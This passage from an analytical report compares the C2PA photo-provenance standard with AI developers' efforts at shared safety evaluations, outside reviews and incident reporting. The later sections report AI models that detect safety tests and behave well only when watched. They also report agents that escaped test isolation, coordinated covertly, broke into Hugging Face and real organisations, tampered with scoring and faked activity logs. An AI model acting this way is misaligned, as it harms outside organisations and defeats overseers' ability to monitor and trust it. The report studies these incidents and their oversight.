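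Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. In its announcements, C2PA gave almost the same reason for all four, to make digital content more transparent. The one for OpenAI also mentions rebuilding trust, the one for Meta mentions the people who use its apps, and the one for Amazon mentions its adoption of the credentials.

Political pressure probably explains the timing better. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that Google, OpenAI and other AI companies had promised the Biden administration that they would develop ways to tell users when content was AI-generated. Joining C2PA let them show progress on that promise. The companies also had different roles in making and distributing media. OpenAI made images and needed a way to mark them. Google made images, sold phones with cameras and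 owned YouTube. Meta owned Facebook and Instagram, where many of the marked images would end up.

### How a photograph carries its history

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose a photojournalist uses a camera like it:

1. The camera records a set of statements, called assertions, such as its model and the time.
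2. It computes a hash of the image data and adds that to the assertions.
3. It signs the result with a secret key and includes a certificate for that key, of the same kind that websites use. The signed bundle is called a manifest.
4. It stores the manifest inside the photo file.
5. An editor at the newspaper crops the photo. The editing software adds a second manifest, which records the crop, points back to the first manifest and contains a hash of the new version.
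6. A reader opens the photo in a program called a validator. It recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, looks up who issued the certificates and displays the history.

If someone repaints part of the picture without signing it again, the hashes no longer match. Deleting the manifest leaves an ordinary photo with nothing for the validator to check. Even a valid manifest doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a screen showing a fake picture will correctly sign the result as a photograph.

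### Whose signatures count

Anyone can create a key and sign a picture in Leica's name, so a validator needs a list of certificate issuers to trust. C2PA publishes one and also runs a conformance program. A company whose camera or software passes can get a certificate from an issuer on the list. Even if software outside the program follows the specification exactly, a validator that relies on C2PA's list will treat its signatures as coming from an unknown source. The list resembles a browser's root program, except that one coalition maintains it.

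This makes C2PA less open than its licence terms suggest. A volunteer who writes free camera software pays nothing for the standard's text or the patents, but needs C2PA's approval before other people's validators will recognise the software's signatures. Adobe, Google and Microsoft sit on C2PA's governing committee, and all three make products that could compete with the volunteer's.

C2PA (2025) describes its goal as opt-in adoption by a wide range of individuals, organisations and devices, subject to suitable security and privacy requirements. This implies a reply to the complaint, which is that a list open to everyone would also admit forgers. The specification also lets a validator trust issuers that are not on C2PA's list, so a news agency could recognise the software its own freelancers use. This works well for organisations that check pictures professionally, but it does little for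 the volunteer, because few members of the public will edit a list they have never heard of.

The reply also depends on C2PA testing the products it certifies. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification rests largely on companies' own statements, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. The photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Both had passed the conformance program, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal which picture someone is viewing.

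Browser makers faced a similar weakness and responded by shortening certificate lifetimes. Short lifetimes work badly for photographs, which someone may need to check years later. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A trusted timestamp should solve this by showing that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. But Golaszewski and colleagues replaced timestamps without the validators detecting the change. They also changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves location data outside the signed part of the file.

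The researchers conclude that C2PA meets none of five security goals. This is a little harsh, since C2PA claims only two of them, but it fails those two as well when validators still accept a revoked key. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in January 2026 and none in the next version, in April.

### What survives an upload

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

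The news site Indicator ran a larger test that month and repeated it in 2026, in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded output from ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard provenance signals.

| Test | Uploads | Share labelled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
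| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Output of ten AI tools on four platforms | 61% |

Labelling seems to be improving. Every platform except Instagram got better between Indicator's two tests. The rise from 33% to 61% is a poor measure of the improvement, though, because the tests used different tools and platforms.

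A label also gives a viewer less information than the credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip the signals after an upload, so a viewer may see an "AI" label but can't check who signed the file. The researchers also had experts examine 500 posts on subjects such as elections and public health. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. All of these tests used synthetic material, so it is unclear whether platforms handle a photojournalist's signed picture any better.

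### Why members ignore their own standard

Meta, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sat on C2PA's steering committee when their platforms stripped the credentials from the Post's video. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add credentials even to pictures from its own meta.ai. Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, thinks the companies have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lack only the will.

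Platforms may have a reason not to label AI-generated posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement, which platforms sell to advertisers. A camera maker, by contrast, can advertise signed photographs whatever its rivals do. The Linux Foundation's *LF Standards & Community Specifications* lists Samsung phones and Nikon and Leica cameras among the products that use the standard. As with passkeys and Do Not Track, the standard spread where a firm gained from adopting it even if others did not.

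C2PA had patent terms in place from the start, and anyone with a few accounts can check a platform's compliance by uploading a picture. Meeting these two of the six conditions was not enough. C2PA can drop a dishonest signer from its list, but it has nothing to withhold from a platform that ignores signatures. Its own list of tasks includes "promoting" adoption by social media.

Platforms have one respectable reason to remove metadata, which is that it can expose people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to send damning footage to reporters anonymously. But a platform could protect her by removing names and keeping the rest of the metadata.

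Patchy adoption also weakens the credentials that do survive. A forger can delete a file's credentials, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that only suspicion of unmarked files would deter this, which requires real content to carry credentials too. As an invented example, suppose that half the pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and that 60% of those and 5% of the real photos still carry credentials. A picture without credentials then has a 30% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50% for all pictures, so missing credentials make it look more genuine. If 95% of real photos carried credentials, the chance would be 89%.

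### Watermarks and Apple's separate system

Metadata gets lost when people upload or screenshot images. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the American National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts recommended back-ups, including an invisible watermark in the picture itself and a fingerprint that lets software find the original record. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark from its rival Google DeepMind, to its images for the same reason. The two companies could do this without waiting for social media platforms to change anything.

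Apple built its own system, Reference Image, which it introduced in September 2026 as an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor signs the raw picture before any other software can handle it. Apple's servers later turn this into a viewable image and sign it with a key that is the same for all users, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for signing after capture, for depending on every program in the editing chain and for sometimes tying a picture to a person or device.

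In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) considers Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts what the sensor captured. Gregory runs WITNESS and has worked on C2PA's guidelines about possible harms, so his praise for a competing design carries some weight. Apple can also revoke fraudulent images, which is difficult for C2PA's validators. But Apple's system covers only one company's newest phones and doesn't record later edits, and Apple alone decides whose pictures qualify. Apple released a better design quickly at the risk of leaving the world with two systems, like the firm in Farrell and Saloner's model that ships without waiting for the committee.

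### What European and Californian law has added

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it visibly, but people acting privately are exempt, and they post much of what appears on social media. According to Masnick, the rules forced Anthropic to watermark the text its models write.

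The law is less strict with platforms, where C2PA has had the most trouble. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks such as those to elections and public health. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way but does not strictly require them. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that neither the act nor the public guidance on it specifies what a label should look like or how platforms should detect AI content.

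Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more direct law in California in October 2025. It requires large platforms to make information about whether content is AI-generated or altered "conspicuously available", as quoted by The Washington Post. The requirement takes effect in January 2027 and will be the first real test of whether a legal penalty can put pressure on platforms, which C2PA's membership agreement does not do.

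## 2023 to 2026: AI companies and shared evaluations

Anyone with the right software can check the signature on a photograph, but no equivalent check exists for the claim that an AI model will refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, or that it won't sabotage the code it writes. Each frontier developer writes its own tests for these behaviours, runs them in its own way and decides which results to publish.

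A shared evaluation would let outsiders compare results across developers. Developers could all run the same test, report the results of their own tests in a common form, or let a rival test their models with its own questions.

Even a shared way of reporting results would help. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 5%. A developer that allows 50 attempts and counts any success will report about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Both reports are accurate, but nobody can compare them without knowing how many attempts each developer allowed.

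### Why a safety test is harder to standardise than a certificate

Publishing a safety test can spoil it, whereas publishing the rules for checking a certificate doesn't help a forger. The test questions spread across the web, developers train their next models on text from the web, and those models learn the expected answers without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose a model handles 80% of dangerous requests safely, but its training data included 30% of the test's questions and it gets all of those right. It will score 86% (30% + 0.7 × 80%), although learning those answers made it no safer.

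Secret questions avoid this, but rival companies all have to trust whoever keeps them. Many frontier models also run only on their developer's servers, so the developer receives every secret question during testing and has to promise not to store it.

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know whose unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

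Secrecy doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's newer models often can, and may then give the answers testers expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

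If a model misbehaves in 10% of certain real situations, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%. A larger test will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. More realistic tests would help, because models can recognise a test from inconsistencies in its fake setting. But a standard usually stays the same for years, so each new generation of models has more opportunity to learn what the test looks like.

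### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

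| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored 100% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
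| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the user | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. It judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI said it was valuable that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, covered areas outside its own testing priorities.

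The results don't show which company's models were safer. In one test, for example, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written to trip up its own models. Claude slightly outperformed o3, as one would expect from a test aimed at OpenAI's weak points. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions.

The results on made-up facts show why developers would find it hard to agree on a common pass mark. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The first is safer if the standard counts wrong answers, but the second is more useful if it counts right ones. Each developer would want the measure that favours its own model, much as Netscape and Microsoft each preferred their own protocol.

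That summer Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tool in breach of terms that forbid using Claude to develop competing products (The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A company could therefore test a rival's models only as long as the rival allowed it.

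### The second agreement

A year later the companies nearly agreed to a formal version, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding contract that the two companies and their lawyers discussed early in 2026. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) says they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

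Ehsan, who writes for investors, points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The risk of distillation is a good reason to keep rivals away from an unreleased model, but this contract covered only models that paying customers could already use. Legal liability is a more plausible obstacle. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a danger and OpenAI kept selling the model, an injured customer could use the warning in court. The 2025 exercise went ahead despite some of the same risk, though, so liability can't be the whole explanation either.

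Antitrust law doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from cooperating with competitors on safety. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption (Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*).

Elon Musk's July proposal went further than the abandoned contract. Leading developers would review each other's models before release, and the government would step in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would catch problems earlier, but it would also give rivals access to the models the contract had left out.

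### AILuminate: a common test with hidden questions

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI chips, released AILuminate in December 2024. Engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia worked on it with academics and civil society groups. It tests whether a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
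- weapons of mass destruction, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and theft of intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice

The first version had about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. A group of AI models judges the answers, and the grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from small, freely available models. The last column below assumes 12,000 hidden prompts and an invented rate of 3% unacceptable answers from the reference.

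| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 12 to 179 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 180 to 540 |
| Fair | Up to three times the reference's rate | 541 to 1,080 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | More than 1,080 |

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models received a rating of Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o received a rating of Good. The only model rated Poor was OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, which remained available to download after the rating.

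AILuminate shows that rivals can agree on a common test, a grading scale and an organization to keep the questions. Agreeing on it was easier than agreeing on a test for the dangers of frontier models would be, because AILuminate could specify what an unacceptable answer to a question about suicide looks like, and a developer with a low grade risked little beyond embarrassment. The first version also graded single answers, which reveal little about how an agent behaves when it works unsupervised for hours.

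### Common methods and government testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, published technical reports in 2025 on how its members assess dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. The reports give developers a shared vocabulary, for example to distinguish an automated set of questions from a trial that measures how much a model helps a novice. They don't set a score that a model must reach before release.

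Britain and the United States announced AI testing institutes in November 2023. A year later they published a joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The American institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known methods. Anthropic had given the institutes access voluntarily and had already released the model in October. Neither institute could have blocked the release.

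Government testers can, however, publish bad news. In 2026 the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published a further analysis. The test revealed a real problem but also caused harm, so a standard for testing agents would also have to cover the tester's precautions.

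### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews start from a document in which a developer argues that its models pose little risk. Anthropic publishes these risk reports with some passages removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed an early report, using drafts with and without those passages. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer determined to game the review could have done so.

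| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report and other material | Anthropic had presented most of the evidence clearly, but some analysis needed work |
| May: risk from models automating research | Unpublished material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October: misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend | Only the internal report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
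| November: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The private report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

An outsider can judge whether an argument supports its conclusion without collecting new evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did this in March. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected the argument that the risk was very low. By then, METR (2026) had updated that review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make, and had kept its verdict.

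Establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

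METR had much better access in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers catch up (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. METR had seen the removed evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

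METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day and raised the possibility that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that a reviewer without formal power can have some influence, though it doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement. Preparing for a review can also reveal problems. In August, while collecting test transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that an earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

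The reviews still require much more trust from readers than a certificate log does. Anyone can check the log's hashes to see whether its operator altered old entries, but readers can't check whether METR misread the removed evidence.

### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about catastrophic risks from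 AI.

METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That avoids one weakness of the certificate system, in which certificate authorities paid their own auditors, including those who had passed DigiNotar. But METR depends on developers for access, much as an audit firm depends on clients for fees. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists since 2023, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

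Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October 2026 it began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. The new terms address some of the complaints about access and publication, but METR's staff lack the authority of bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss.

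METR has also come closer than anyone else to a shared evaluation of frontier developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. All four companies took part voluntarily in what METR called a pilot.

### Who controls the tests

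| Effort | Who holds the questions | Who pays | Who may publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company holds its own | Each company | Both companies | No obligation |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Mainly MLCommons' members | MLCommons | A low grade |
| British and American institutes | The institutes | Taxpayers | The institutes and the developer | A critical report |
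| METR's reviews | No fixed set of questions | METR's donors | METR, often without confidential details | Pressure to revise the report |

None of these arrangements lets the tester keep a model off the market. The White House accord of 2026 adds deadlines for outside auditors, but an audit alone does not set a standard that a model must meet.

### The six conditions applied to shared evaluations

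| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Shared loss | Partly: a disaster would bring regulation for everyone, but a rival's smaller failures can win a company customers |
| Profit elsewhere | Partly: frontier developers don't live by selling tests, but a bad result hurts the product they do sell |
| Settled patents | Mostly irrelevant: trade secrets and terms of use are the bigger obstacle |
| Checkable compliance | Weak: outsiders can repeat some tests on released models, but can't tell whether a model recognised them |
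| Power to exclude | No: none of the testers has it |
| Outside pressure | Yes, and growing |

The pressure comes partly from the leading companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to have new federal rules on evaluating frontier models also apply to Meta and SpaceXAI, which lagged behind them (Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*). Similarly, certificate authorities in 2011 would accept more expensive checks only if their competitors had to make them too. The lobbying also serves the leaders' commercial interests, because fixed costs burden smaller developers more.

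A gatekeeper could come from outside the companies being tested. Cloud providers, for example, could refuse to host models that fail a shared test. But Ehsan reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and made a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter. Microsoft would be blocking a company it partly owns, whereas Google competed with the certificate authorities it removed from Chrome. Governments, insurers and large corporate customers have less of a conflict of interest, but so far they have much less technical knowledge of the models than browser makers had of certificates.

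### What the history predicts

The earlier cases suggest that developers will soon agree on common formats and methods. Each would prefer its own but would lose little by adopting another's, and others would easily notice if a developer left out the number of attempts. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standardised testing tools would make future rounds easier.

Under a binding pass mark, a company that delays a model because it failed a test loses sales to any rival that releases anyway, just as a certificate authority that verifies applicants loses sales to a competitor that skips the check. The record of certificate authorities and chemical companies suggests that a binding pass mark will hold only if a government, a cloud provider or a group of large customers refuses models that fail. This prediction would be wrong if several competing developers repeatedly held back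 models that failed a shared test when nobody could punish them for releasing those models.

The comparison with certificates may fail for a more basic reason, however. An applicant either controlled a domain name or did not, so when the public logs exposed a false certificate, browser makers knew that somebody had broken a rule. Nobody yet knows what score would show that a frontier model is safe, and a model that recognises the test can score well even if it is unsafe. Even a gatekeeper as powerful as Google would therefore not know which models to exclude. It might make matters worse by certifying a dangerous model, as auditors did when they approved DigiNotar despite its one weak password.

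A gatekeeper could avoid part of this problem by enforcing rules about developers' conduct instead of test scores. It could require developers to admit outside testers, disclose the conditions of every test and explain every failure, and reject those that refused. Google likewise removed Entrust largely because of how it had handled its mistakes. Such rules would expose careless or secretive developers, but they would do much less about a careful developer whose model had learned to behave well whenever it detected signs that it was being tested.

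## 2025 to 2026: AI companies and the reporting of incidents

Google could judge how Entrust handled its mistakes because Entrust had to explain them in public. AI developers have no such obligation. Their first shared arrangement for warning one another was private and run by the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the Forum's members tell one another

When the Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to set up secure ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. The first agreement took 20 months. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, the Forum said that all its members had signed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

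- weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data
- threats from people who try to break into a model or manipulate it
- a model's ability to cause large-scale harm, for example by helping to make a biological weapon, by hacking or by acting on its own

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information shared through it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The Forum says its legal arrangements also protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

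Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models. Warning OpenAI would take little effort, and both companies would suffer if somebody used the jailbreak to make a weapon. But each would rather receive warnings than give them, because a warning can reveal the sender's weaknesses. In a group of six companies, the others will notice if a member never contributes, but they can't tell what a regular contributor is holding back.

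Outsiders can tell even less about how well the exchange works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their models as a result, but it gives no numbers and describes no cases. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. The exchange may work well, but nobody outside it knows how many warnings members have sent.

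In April 2026 members also shared information about rivals that were copying their models. The shared loss was commercial this time, since a cheap copy takes sales from every company whose model it imitates. Companies have a reason to cooperate against a common competitor, so this is weak evidence that they would share information about a failure that embarrassed only one of them. The sharing also came closer to the limits of antitrust law. Comparing ways to detect copying is legally safer for competitors than agreeing on which customers to refuse.

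### A test that became an attack

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

The attackers were OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out, found ways to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

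| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, and testing later resumes |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
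| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The managers who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of what the other team saw in May. OpenAI, which intends to rely on monitoring software that reads its models' reasoning, estimates in retrospect that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

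The first disclosure did not satisfy other researchers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a competitor, asked for a transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked, therefore provided the best public account of what the models had done for another month.

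OpenAI's explanation also changed, which shows that a company can report an incident within two days and still need weeks to learn why it happened. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that the models had been intent on finding the test's solutions. By August it had concluded that most agents already had the solutions, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had obtained them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. They found that the agents' main aim was to tamper with the scoring so that it would not expose their cheating.

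### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and that more than 700 had joined the attack. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had failed to preserve about a tenth of the activity logs. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and OpenAI's response after the attack.

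The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them (Mission Local). OpenAI's own report covers some of this, including the missed warning in May. But the company decided which questions independent investigators could ask about its conduct. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the investigation of a crash. Entrust, by contrast, could not control what people asked it in Mozilla's bug tracker.

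Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed in late July that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth case. In August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in, and Google confirmed another in September. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and described six cases of "unexpected or concerning" conduct by its models (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). The framework is a promising step towards regular reporting, although OpenAI still chooses what to include.

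### Why California required no report

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury.
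- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

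The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the theft of some datasets and credentials caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth definition could apply. METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. It could therefore reasonably be argued that OpenAI had to report the incident if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though the law does not define how much greater the risk must be.

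State officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the logs. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

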